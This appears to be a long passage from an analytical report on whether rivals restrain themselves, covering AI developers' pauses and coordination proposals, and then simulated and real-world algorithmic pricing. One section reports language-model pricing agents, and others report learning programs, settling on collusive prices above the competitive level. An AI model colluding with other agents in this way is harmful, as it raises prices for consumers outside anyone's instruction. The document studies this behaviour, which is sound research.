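A developer might pause after an accident even if it never expected to deal with its rivals again, because another accident could harm it more than the delay would. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weak evidence that the prospect of future dealings with rivals restrains AI developers. They do show that a leading developer can pause without a guarantee that the others will too.

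Anthropic's delay in November had no such trigger. The company postponed pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time.

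Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve later ones. In the same essay, Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. A prisoner's dilemma would produce such a gap, because a firm that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a rule for all firms barely changes their relative positions. But Anthropic called the shorter wait an experiment and may extend it, so practical caution could explain part of the difference.

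*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how one firm's restraint could spread without retaliation. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and claims that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and says that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

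In the running example, such a reputation would add a bonus to A's payoff whenever A holds back. A bonus of half a point would lower the minimum δ for A from 0.5 to 0.375, and a bonus of more than 2 points would make restraint A's best choice even in a single encounter. But a practice attracts recruits mainly while it is unusual, so suppose A earns the bonus only when B races. If the bonus is worth more than 1 point, A does better to hold back alone than to join the race, but B still gains by racing while A holds back, so the bonus can get restraint started without making it mutual.

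Leading by example has another drawback. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to get other developers to follow its example, and that this also draws them into a faster race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in February 2026, shows how competition limits unilateral restraint. It makes pausing depend on the company's lead over its rivals, whereas a trigger strategy would make it depend on what the rivals do. Anthropic may therefore not pause even if a close rival cooperates fully. The rival could make a pause more likely by falling further behind, but few competitors would want to cooperate on those terms.

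### Matched promises and agreements without penalties

Developers came closest to reciprocity in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents, and he immediately committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company would do the same (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

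As the two men worded their promises, neither depended on the other being kept. On-site evaluators don't slow training, but they could make reciprocal restraint possible later by shortening the response lag. If B learns of A's larger training run only when A releases the finished model, the lag may exceed a year. If evaluators could report the run within weeks, most of the remaining lag would be the time B takes to decide how to respond.

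Early evidence suggests that outsiders can work at this speed. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. In November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. A rival would want to know this when deciding whether to keep holding back. However, thezvi argues that the developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. Developers could still cheat in areas evaluators can't see.

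Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also from September, advocates similar steps across the industry. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, so it is unenforced unless other signatories choose to retaliate. The incident hotline that the United States and China agreed to set up that month could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't oblige either side to slow down.

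Many employees of frontier AI companies want stronger tools for controlling the pace of AI development. In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 1,224 of them wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The letter is evidence that people on several sides see the dilemma, but it doesn't change their employers' payoffs.

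### From promises to reciprocity

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, shows what the missing link might look like. It describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities and resume only once it meets certain safety thresholds. The versions range from voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law. In one of the middle versions, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who have agreed that all of them will pause if any model fails. A developer whose model fails then loses no ground to the others, so it has less reason to hide a bad result.

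Such an agreement still needs a punishment for a developer that keeps training. The others could resume training too, in which case the calculation above would apply, or a government could fine the defector. In the running example, a penalty above 2 points that is sure to be imposed makes restraint A's best choice whatever B does, so A's choice no longer depends on forecasts or response lags. The exception is a defector that expects to win so much that it could pay the fine or escape the law.

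Competition law complicates agreements among companies. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily while legislation is pending, and that he expects evaluators to help by making the standards verifiable.

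They would also have to agree on which standard to use. OpenAI proposes limits based on a model's capability, measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It has published its own progress on this measure, though this is commercially sensitive, and that makes the company easier for rivals to monitor. Amodei's proposals include waiting periods before a company may use a new model to work on its successors. Each company may prefer the rule that burdens it less, even if both prefer either rule to none.

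Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* analyses this kind of disagreement, but between developers choosing features that would keep their AI systems from fighting each other. If one developer is clearly ahead and moves first, the other does best to adopt its choice. In a close race, both must choose without seeing what the other has done, so their choices may not match. Repetition can make this worse, because a player may refuse an agreement now in the hope of getting a better one later.

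Suppose that A's preferred standard gives A 4 points a round, B's gives A 2.5, and no agreement gives it 1. A can accept B's standard now, or hold out for one round and accept it then if B hasn't given way. Holding out is worthwhile if the chance that B gives way is at least (1 − δ)/δ. With a six-month lag, that threshold is about 22 per cent on the two-year forecast and 4 per cent on the 24-year one, so a longer horizon makes A more willing to delay an agreement as well as to keep one.

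Verification is the main obstacle to restraint between states. *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, describes how Amodei ranks possible agreements with authoritarian governments from easiest to hardest: bans on clearly dangerous uses, joint testing of models, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and a general slowdown. He thinks a general slowdown is unlikely soon because governments would struggle to verify it and might cheat. Starting with the easier agreements would be a form of gradualism, and a government that planned to cheat on a general slowdown could still honour the earlier ones until the slowdown began.

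It also matters whether domestic or international rules come first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the organisation's longer plan puts international coordination first. An American law could resolve the dilemma between OpenAI and Anthropic but leave the one between the United States and China. If the law slowed American developers enough to make a Chinese win plausible, China would have more to gain from defecting. Amodei therefore combines his proposals with tighter export controls on advanced chips, which would help preserve the American lead.

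### Racing in *Intelligence Rising*

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise that simulates a simplified version of the AI rivalry. Teams represent governments and technology companies, usually American and Chinese. In each turn they choose policies and divide their research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some actions secret. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects the observations of three people who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

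Racing was the usual outcome, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe frequencies in words and give no counts. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. In most games states raced through companies, for instance by funding them, and in a large minority they competed directly. In quite a few games the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it reaching the most advanced level of AI.

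Teams rarely agreed to slow the development of that AI or to develop it jointly, and defections were common when they did. After a treaty, the person running the game could ask each team in secret whether it would comply. Cheating was harder when teams had put more effort into verification, but at least one team with substantial research resources usually still cheated. Agreements drafted hurriedly near the end of the game often collapsed into cyber or military conflict in the final minutes.

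Part of this may come from the format. A workshop has a known last turn, so late defections there are weak evidence about a rivalry with no known end. The teams also had victory conditions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, which the running example is not. The three observers helped design the game, decided the results of many moves and co-wrote the paper. Written records existed for only 17 of the 43 games.

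Two observations are more useful to an adviser than how often teams raced. More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so there was often no single winner, even though the game was built around a race. Building up military force also seemed to destabilise games less than building up cyber power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this may be because teams could not hide a military build-up but could often hide a cyber one until it was too late for rivals to respond.

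## How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high, and what holds the prices up

In simulated markets, simple pricing programs often settle on prices well above the competitive level, even though they are not told to cooperate and cannot communicate. Many economists interpret this as tacit collusion sustained by the threat of retaliation. If they are right, software can learn to use that threat through trial and error. But prices could also stay high because the programs never learned to compete, in which case the simulations would be poor evidence about whether capable rivals would show restraint.

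### Two sellers and fifteen prices

The standard simulation comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two firms sell similar but not identical products, which cost them 1 per unit. In every round, the firms simultaneously choose one of 15 prices, ranging from about 1.43 to 1.97. Each customer buys one of the products or nothing, and a lower price attracts more customers. The game has no known last round, and δ is 0.95.

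If the firms met only once, each would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223. If one owner controlled both, it would charge about 1.93 for each product and earn 0.337 from each. A firm that undercuts a rival charging this monopoly price can earn up to 0.412 for one round. These three profits correspond to 1, 3 and 5 in the running example, and the same formula gives a minimum δ of (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.4, so permanent retaliation could easily sustain the monopoly price at a δ of 0.95. The simulation tests whether programs that know nothing about demand or each other learn to do something similar.

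### Learning one cell at a time

The programs use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which action works best in each situation. The situation, or state, is the pair of prices that the firms charged in the last round. Each firm can choose from 15 prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. Each program keeps a table of 3,375 cells, with a row for every state and a column for every price. The number in a cell, Q(s, p), is the program's current estimate of its total discounted profit if it charges price p in state s and afterwards always chooses the price with the highest estimate.

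In each round, a program finds the row for the current state and usually charges the price with the highest number. It earns a profit π, sees the new state s′ and corrects the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × (highest number in the row for s′)].

The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how far one new experience moves the estimate. Suppose both firms have been charging the monopoly price and a program's estimate for undercutting is 6.5. It undercuts, earns 0.412 and enters a price war, where the highest estimate in the row is 6.0. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.5 + 0.15 × (0.412 + 0.95 × 6.0), or about 6.44. The estimate falls even though the round was very profitable, because the price war lowers the expected profit from later rounds. A program could learn in this way that undercutting doesn't pay, without any concept of cheating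 or punishment.

The program sometimes picks a price at random, because if it always charged the price that looked best, it would never learn the values of the other cells. The chance of a random pick in round t is exp(−βt). In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so the chance is 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds, 14 per cent after 500,000 and 2 per cent after a million.

With two learners, each program's best choice depends on a rival whose behaviour keeps changing, and no theorem guarantees that the tables will settle. In practice, nearly all of them settled. Calvano and colleagues stopped each session once neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. Reaching that point typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds or more.

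### High prices, and a price war after a cut

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and measured collusion with an index based on profits, where 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is the monopoly outcome.

| Simulation | Average collusion index |
|---|---|
| Two firms, 15 prices, δ of 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| Two firms, 100 prices | 0.70 |
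| Two firms, δ of 0.35 | 0.16 |

The average index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which random pricing faded, so the result did not depend on a particular choice of these settings.

To see why neither program cut its price, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs' tables had settled, then made one program charge the most profitable undercutting price for a single round before returning to its own rule. The other program cut its price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program dropped to about 1.54. The price war usually ended after five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of sessions.

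The programs never learned permanent retaliation. Under that strategy, a single random price cut would have locked both sellers into a price war, the weakness Axelrod saw in his tournaments.

The effect of δ also fits the theory of repeated games. The index fell smoothly as δ fell, and it was only 0.16 when δ was 0.35, below the minimum of about 0.4. Little of that is collusion, because the gaps between the 15 allowed prices can produce an index of about 0.12 even when the sellers compete. Programs that had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish anyone, also ended up close to the competitive level.

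As δ fell further towards zero, however, the index rose slightly again, even though players who care less about the future should collude less. Calvano and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of the update rule, because a lower δ also makes the programs revise their estimates faster. If so, comparing results at different values of δ isolates the effect of caring about the future less cleanly than it seems to.

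### Taking turns, and learning faster

In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had Q-learning sellers take turns changing their prices. The sellers learned collusive equilibria when they had few possible prices to choose from. As the number of possible prices grew, they increasingly ended up in asymmetric price cycles that were still above the competitive level. Each price stays fixed for two rounds, so a seller always responds to a price it can see. Calvano and colleagues note that this may make coordination easier, and that real pricing software does not have to take turns.

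A more practical objection is that the algorithms learn slowly. If sellers set a new price every hour, a million rounds would take more than a century. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) replaced the table with neural networks that can choose any price in a range. What the networks learn from one price also changes their estimates for nearby prices, and they experiment more where they are less certain. In 100 simulated markets, the networks reached an average index of about 0.30 within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly prices.

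Frick then forced one seller at a time to cut its price for one round. The cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of these tests. In those tests, the rival punished the cut for one round and prices then rose gradually. Where the cut was profitable, it typically raised average profit over 100 rounds by only hundredths of a per cent. A rise of 0.01 per cent in that average is equivalent to 1 per cent of a single round's profit.

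These results are weaker evidence of learned punishment than they first appear. Sellers that picked prices at random would have scored about 0.40, more than the trained networks did on average. The share of unprofitable cuts was also no lower before the networks had learned to raise prices. After 10,000 rounds it was 41 per cent, though prices were still near the competitive level and a seller had little to gain by cutting them. Another type of neural network that Frick tried passed 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds, but only by charging high prices whatever its rival did. A rival could have undercut it without being punished, so a high index alone is not evidence that sellers are deterred by a threat of punishment.

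### Language models as sellers

A language model doesn't need such training because it has already learned a good deal about markets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer used two copies of GPT-4, now an old model, to run both sellers in nearly the same market. In each of 300 rounds, each copy received up to 100 rounds of past prices and results, along with the plans it had written for itself in the previous round, and set a new price.

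Fish and colleagues compared two instructions. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit. The first also warned against actions that would undermine profitability, while the second encouraged exploration and mentioned that pricing below the competitor can increase sales. Neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. Over 21 runs with each instruction, prices in the last 50 rounds were above the competitive level under both. They were much higher under the first, where profits often came close to monopoly profits.

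Because the models wrote out their plans, Fish and colleagues could run a test that is impossible with a table of numbers. They returned to earlier moments in finished runs, replaced a model's plans with text expressing a wish to avoid a price war, and asked for a price again. The new prices were significantly higher. The models also tended to follow a rival's price increases and cuts with their own. Written concern about retaliation therefore helped keep these prices up. It is harder to tell whether that concern was justified, because the rival might never have started a price war, or might not have fought hard enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

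The size of the effect depends on the model. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and also found higher prices under the first instruction. Prices were above the competitive level in 76 per cent of those runs, but above the monopoly level in only about 5 per cent. Under the second instruction, the average price was below the competitive level. Fish and colleagues reported that their main findings held for models newer than GPT-4, so Garra's weaker result may be specific to DeepSeek-V3.1.

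### Other explanations for the high prices

Several researchers have found that prices can rise, or a price war can follow a price cut, without any effective threat. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) describes these findings before adding its own.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes changed what the pricing programs learn from each round. An ordinary Q-learning program updates its value estimate only for the price it charged. If it also receives an estimate of what every other price would have earned, it immediately learns that a lower price would have been more profitable. This extra information drove prices down to the competitive level when the programs maximized only current profit. Such programs give no weight to future punishment, so their earlier high prices must have come from missing information.

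Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, replied that the programs Asker and colleagues studied explore differently. A program can explore mechanically if every number in its table starts out far too high. Each price it tries then earns less than the table predicted, so it moves on to the next. Calzolari and colleagues maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accepted that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible, and examined how the rate and manner of exploration separate these cases from genuine collusion.

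Banchio and Mantegazza found that learners can also coordinate by accident, because their errors are correlated. Suppose two programs play the running example with no memory of each other's moves, so neither can punish the other. Each keeps one estimate for restraint and one for defection. While both defect, each earns 1, so both estimates for defection fall. Their estimates for restraint were last updated when both restrained and each earned 3. Both programs therefore tend to return to restraint at about the same time.

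*Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, shows that a pair of pricing rules can produce the whole pattern seen after a forced price cut without being an equilibrium or a scheme of reward and punishment. In that pattern, the rival cuts its price, prices recover and the cheat loses money. Establishing an equilibrium requires checking every possible deviation, which den Boer and colleagues did for markets with only two prices. The published paper also argues that Q-learning takes too long to find collusive equilibria for them to matter to the firm's objective. A firm would have no reason to wait for them, and might do better with different software that exploits a rival still learning.

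When Epivent and Lambin forced a seller to raise its price instead of cutting it, a price war still followed. This is odd for a cartel, because a seller usually gains when its rival raises its price.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso combined several of these tests. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs for two million rounds each in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The pairs reached an average index of 0.67, computed from prices. The researchers then switched off learning and random pricing, so each program's table became a fixed rule whose behaviour they could work out exactly.

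They first repeated the forced one-round price cut and got the familiar result. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent. On average, the algorithm that cut its price gained 0.035 in that round and lost 0.208 in present value over the rounds that followed.

That test forces the cheat back to its old rule after one round, but a real cheat could choose what to do next. Suppose that B, in the running example, answers a defection by defecting for exactly one round and then returns to restraint, whatever A does during the punishment. If A cheats once and goes straight back to restraint, it gains 2 points and loses 3 in the next round, which leaves it worse off at a δ of 0.95. But if A defects in every round, its payoff alternates between 5 and 1, which after discounting is worth about 3.05 points a round, compared with 3 for steady restraint.

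Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked for such plans in every pair. With the rival's rule fixed, a seller's price in each of the 225 states determines the next state, so they could calculate the most profitable plan exactly. It earned on average 17.5 per cent more than the program's own behaviour, and at most 93.7 per cent more. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs had no better plan available, and in only one pair did both programs lack one. About 94 per cent of the sellers could therefore have earned more by cheating if they had known the rival's rule.

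The calculation assumes that the rival's rule never changes. If the rival kept learning, it might eventually adapt to the exploitation, which could make the gain smaller or temporary. Even so, a threat can hold up prices in this market only if it makes cheating unprofitable for a seller that plans ahead, and the learned rules rarely did. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because, once random pricing has faded, neither program ever tries the plans that would be more profitable.

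In other tests, they examined what triggers the price war. When they forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and prices then recovered as they do after a cut. This shows that the price war can't be a response to harm done by a rival. The result alone doesn't rule out punishment, because an equilibrium strategy may punish any departure from the usual prices, even one that benefits the rival.

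They also traced the prices each pair of programs would set from each of the 225 states. In 89 per cent of pairs, every starting point led to the same final price pair or repeating cycle, so a recovery after a price cut is not evidence of forgiveness in those pairs. Trained pairs still recovered more often and faster than pairs of tables filled with random numbers, returning to their earlier prices in 99 per cent of trials rather than 70 per cent, and in about five rounds rather than about 14.

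Another test put each trained program against an opponent that starts at a cooperative price and, once undercut, charges the competitive price for ever. A program that had learned to respect threats in general should not have undercut this opponent, but 77 per cent did so within four rounds. The programs had never met this opponent in training, so the result shows that whatever they had learned did not carry over to it, but not that they had learned no threat at all.

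The last main test paired programs that had learned with different partners. If each had learned a general strategy for keeping prices high, the new pairs should have done reasonably well. Instead, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when both programs had been charging the same price in their original pairs, so disagreement over the price level can't explain the drop. However, two programs that do punish defections might also fail this test if they had learned different sequences of prices for recovering from a price war and each treated the other's moves as new defections.

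The programs' tables were at least large enough to hold a rule that punishes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand, one that forgives and one that never does, and both fitted into a table of that size.

### The case for genuine collusion

Calvano and colleagues considered the possibility that the recovery is mechanical. When they forced a small price cut, both sellers cut their prices further in the next round before raising them again. A price war would produce this pattern, but a system that simply drifts back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first. They also found that harsher punishments were correlated with higher profits across different learning settings, with a coefficient of 0.76.

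But the further cut is less decisive when the rules are tables, because a table can send prices anywhere before they settle. Calvano and colleagues showed a pair that moved to low prices first from every other state, even when both sellers had deviated together. They also found that 92 per cent of their sessions returned to the long-run prices from every possible state, close to the 89 per cent in the audit. The two teams broadly agree on what the programs do after a shock but disagree about whether to call it punishment.

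They disagree more on the facts about the gains from cheating. In about half of the sessions in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, both programs were playing a best response at the prices they had settled on, and the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think Calvano and colleagues' check covered single departures after which a program returns to its own rule, while theirs covers whole plans. If so, both results can be right. Calvano and colleagues mention solving linear equations, which fits this reading, but they also describe the outcome as a best response to the rival's strategy, which would require comparing whole plans.

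Training may explain some of the difference. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed time and restarted from random prices every 10,000 rounds, instead of continuing until their rules stopped changing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule. A single price cut was unprofitable in all five, and the best plan gained 10.4 per cent on average instead of 17.5. The difference shrank but didn't disappear, and five pairs are too few to show how large it usually is.

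*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) describes an experiment that reduced a program's reward during learning whenever its behaviour depended on whether the rival had just defected. Collusion fell substantially. The penalty discourages any such response to the rival's last price, whether it deters the rival or only brings the pair back to its usual prices, so the result doesn't show which kind of response had kept prices high. The method also includes a separate push towards competitive behaviour, and Sivachandran and Paleja assume the punishment interpretation.

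The audit covers only table-based Q-learning, in one market and at one value of δ. Neural networks may learn differently. In one neural-network run that Frick examined closely, prices gradually returned to a high level after a small cut, but a larger cut sent both sellers to a second resting point near the competitive price, where they stayed. The response therefore depended on the size of the cut, whereas most pairs in the audit had a single resting point. Frick also tested cuts that lasted five rounds. Of the cuts that were unprofitable over one round, 83 per cent were still unprofitable over five. He did not calculate the best possible plan against each network, which is the test that most of the table-based programs failed.

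## Prices in real markets after firms adopt algorithms

Higher prices after firms adopt pricing software have at least four possible explanations. The programs may keep prices high because they have learned that rivals respond to price cuts. This is learned reciprocity, the mechanism in dispute in the simulations. Firms may also use simple rules, such as matching a rival's price at once, which rivals then take into account. Competing firms may share a vendor that pools their data or sets their prices as if they were one company. Or the software may just respond better to demand, charging more when customers are willing to pay more.

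A field study has to find evidence of learned reciprocity, not just higher prices, to show that independent programs learned not to undercut each other.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examines German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public authority in real time. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record shows which stations adopted it, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices.

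In a January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues searched prices from 2016 to 2018 for changes in three measures: how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. Where the number of daily price changes shifted, it rose on average from six to nine, and where the reaction time shifted, it fell from 64 minutes to 54. More than half of the inferred adoption dates fell in the spring and summer of 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise the version accepted for publication, which used four measures and classed about 20 per cent of stations as adopters, compared with about 30 per cent in the draft.

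Stations that adopt software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins (the gap between the pump price, less tax, and the wholesale price). Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. Adoption is cheaper for stations when their brand supports it, and a national brand is unlikely to base its decision to do so on conditions in one postcode.

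The key comparison is among postcodes with exactly two stations. A station should gain from software that only forecasts demand better even when its rival has none, but if the programs weaken competition with each other, margins should rise only when both stations use them. The table shows the estimates from the 2021 draft, with 95 per cent ranges calculated from its standard errors.

| Two-station markets | Change in margin, cents per litre | Range |
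|---|---|---|
| One station adopted | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both adopted | 3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Both adopted, first six months | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| Both adopted, months 7 to 12 | 1.2 | about 0 to 2.4 |
| Both adopted, after a year | 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

Margins averaged about 8.4 cents in two-station markets without adopters, so 3.2 cents is a rise of 38 per cent. Other accounts of the study put the rise at almost 40 per cent (Clark and Ershov, for markets with two or three stations), 28 per cent (a September 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues) and 30 per cent (a webinar summary from MSI, 2024). All three fall within the 2021 estimate's range of about 10 to 66 per cent.

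The pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone. A separate comparison with stations that had no competitor in their postcode is less decisive. Their margins rose by a statistically insignificant 0.3 cents, compared with 0.9 cents for adopters with competitors, but the uncertainty range for the 0.3-cent estimate extends to about 1.3 cents, so the two increases could be the same size.

The main weakness is that the results rely heavily on the brand-based prediction of adoption. Without it, Assad and colleagues found almost no effect on adopters' margins. A second method, based on local broadband quality, supported the result for individual stations, but the broadband data were too coarse for two-station markets. If the brands that adopted most also changed their pricing policy in 2017 for other reasons, the effect attributed to the software could be due to that policy. Only about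 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets ever had two adopters, and few of those had long records after adoption.

### Unequal speed and simple rules

Prices can rise without collusion when one seller reacts faster than another. Brown and MacKay (2023) studied this in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, using hourly prices for allergy drugs at five large online retailers. Their online appendix lists more than three million price observations. The retailers updated their prices at regular but different intervals, and the faster ones appeared to use automatic rules based on rivals' prices.

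Suppose sellers A and B have no costs, and each sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 4. Now suppose B can reprice as soon as it sees A's price. B's most profitable price is 3 plus a quarter of A's, so whenever A cuts its price, B follows part of the way. Cutting its price therefore wins A fewer customers, and A does better to charge about 4.29, to which B responds with 4.07. Both earn more than before, though their prices are still below the 6 a monopolist would charge. This would happen even if they met only once, because neither seller is punishing the other or giving up profit for the sake of a later round.

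MacKay and Weinstein argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) that one firm with better software can start such a price rise. The evidence from the five retailers is strongest on how they set prices. Brown and MacKay estimate the effect on markups by simulating their model, not by comparing prices before and after adoption.

Assad and colleagues tested this explanation in Germany by checking whether a station without the software raised its margin after its rival adopted it. They found no significant change, which is evidence against unequal speed as the main cause. But the test provides little evidence about markets where both stations react quickly, which is where margins rose.

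Simple rules can also lower prices. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that online sellers cut their prices by about 17 per cent around the time they started using automatic repricing tools, and that market prices fell by about 10 per cent. Companies that supply pricing algorithms responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow, and Musolff found that this worked.

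Suppose two programs each undercut the other by a cent until the price falls from $20 to $12, the lowest either will accept. If one returns to $20 every night, the other's undercutting rule raises its price to $19.99. The average price is then well above $12, although neither program learns or makes threats. People designed the reset, even though it resembles an offer of mutual restraint. The estimated price cuts are also open to doubt, because sellers choose when to adopt a tool, and some may adopt it just when they were planning to lower their prices anyway.

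Even programs that learn to coordinate may not raise prices. Zhao and Berman's *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) considers sellers whose programs choose advertising bids as well as prices. If the programs learn to bid less against each other, advertising costs fall and prices can fall too. Zhao and Berman predict lower prices where customers' search costs are high. In their data, greater use of algorithms was associated with lower prices in markets with higher estimated search costs, relative to other markets. This fits the prediction, but a pattern in price levels doesn't show that any program had learned to expect retaliation.

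### Apartment rents and shared software

The German data don't show which software a station used. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, identified the software used in American apartment buildings. They collected adoption dates from archived surveys, press releases and social media, and matched them to yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 the data covered about 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas, and about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software. Until December 2017 nearly all users had either RealPage's YieldStar or its competitor LRO.

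Part of the software's effect on rents and vacancies clearly came from helping landlords respond better to demand. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents than similar buildings without it and filled more of their apartments. During the recovery, they charged more and had more vacancies. Coordination would not produce lower rents in a recession, but in a boom either coordination or better response to demand would produce higher rents and more vacancies.

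Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods and found that where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. If the software only helped buildings respond better to demand, rents and occupancy would move in the same direction. However, higher costs in those neighbourhoods could also raise rents and lower occupancy. The share of buildings using the competing software made no significant difference.

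To separate the effect of coordination on rents from that of costs, the researchers estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. They then tested whether rents better fitted a model in which each building maximises its own profit or one in which all users of the same software maximise their joint profit. Before RealPage bought LRO in 2017, the joint-profit model fitted better for users of each product, but there was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. The researchers estimated that coordination raised markups by $25 per apartment a month in 2019.

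A shared vendor could produce this result even if no algorithm had learned to threaten rivals. The White House Council of Economic Advisers used two figures from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work in its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024). A typical building that raises its rent by 1 per cent loses 4.79 per cent of its demand if it acts alone, but only 1.93 per cent if all buildings do the same. By the standard formula for the most profitable markup, the markup over the cost of supplying one more apartment would be 21 per cent of the rent if each landlord priced alone, and 52 per cent if they priced as one. A program that used the 1.93 per cent figure to price each building would raise rents at once, without needing to watch for defectors.

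With a quarter of apartments using the software, the Council's interpolation between those two figures implies rents about 5 per cent higher, or roughly $70 on a rent of $1,500. That is nearly three times Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25. The Council's calculation leaves out, among other things, how landlords outside the group respond. It is also not independent evidence of coordination. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the White House brief it supports, estimates the cost of coordination but doesn't test whether it occurred. In an article for PYMNTS, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol suggest that limited capacity could explain why the $25 estimate is so small. When most apartments are full, a landlord who raises the rent loses few tenants because rivals have little space for them, so coordination adds little to rents.

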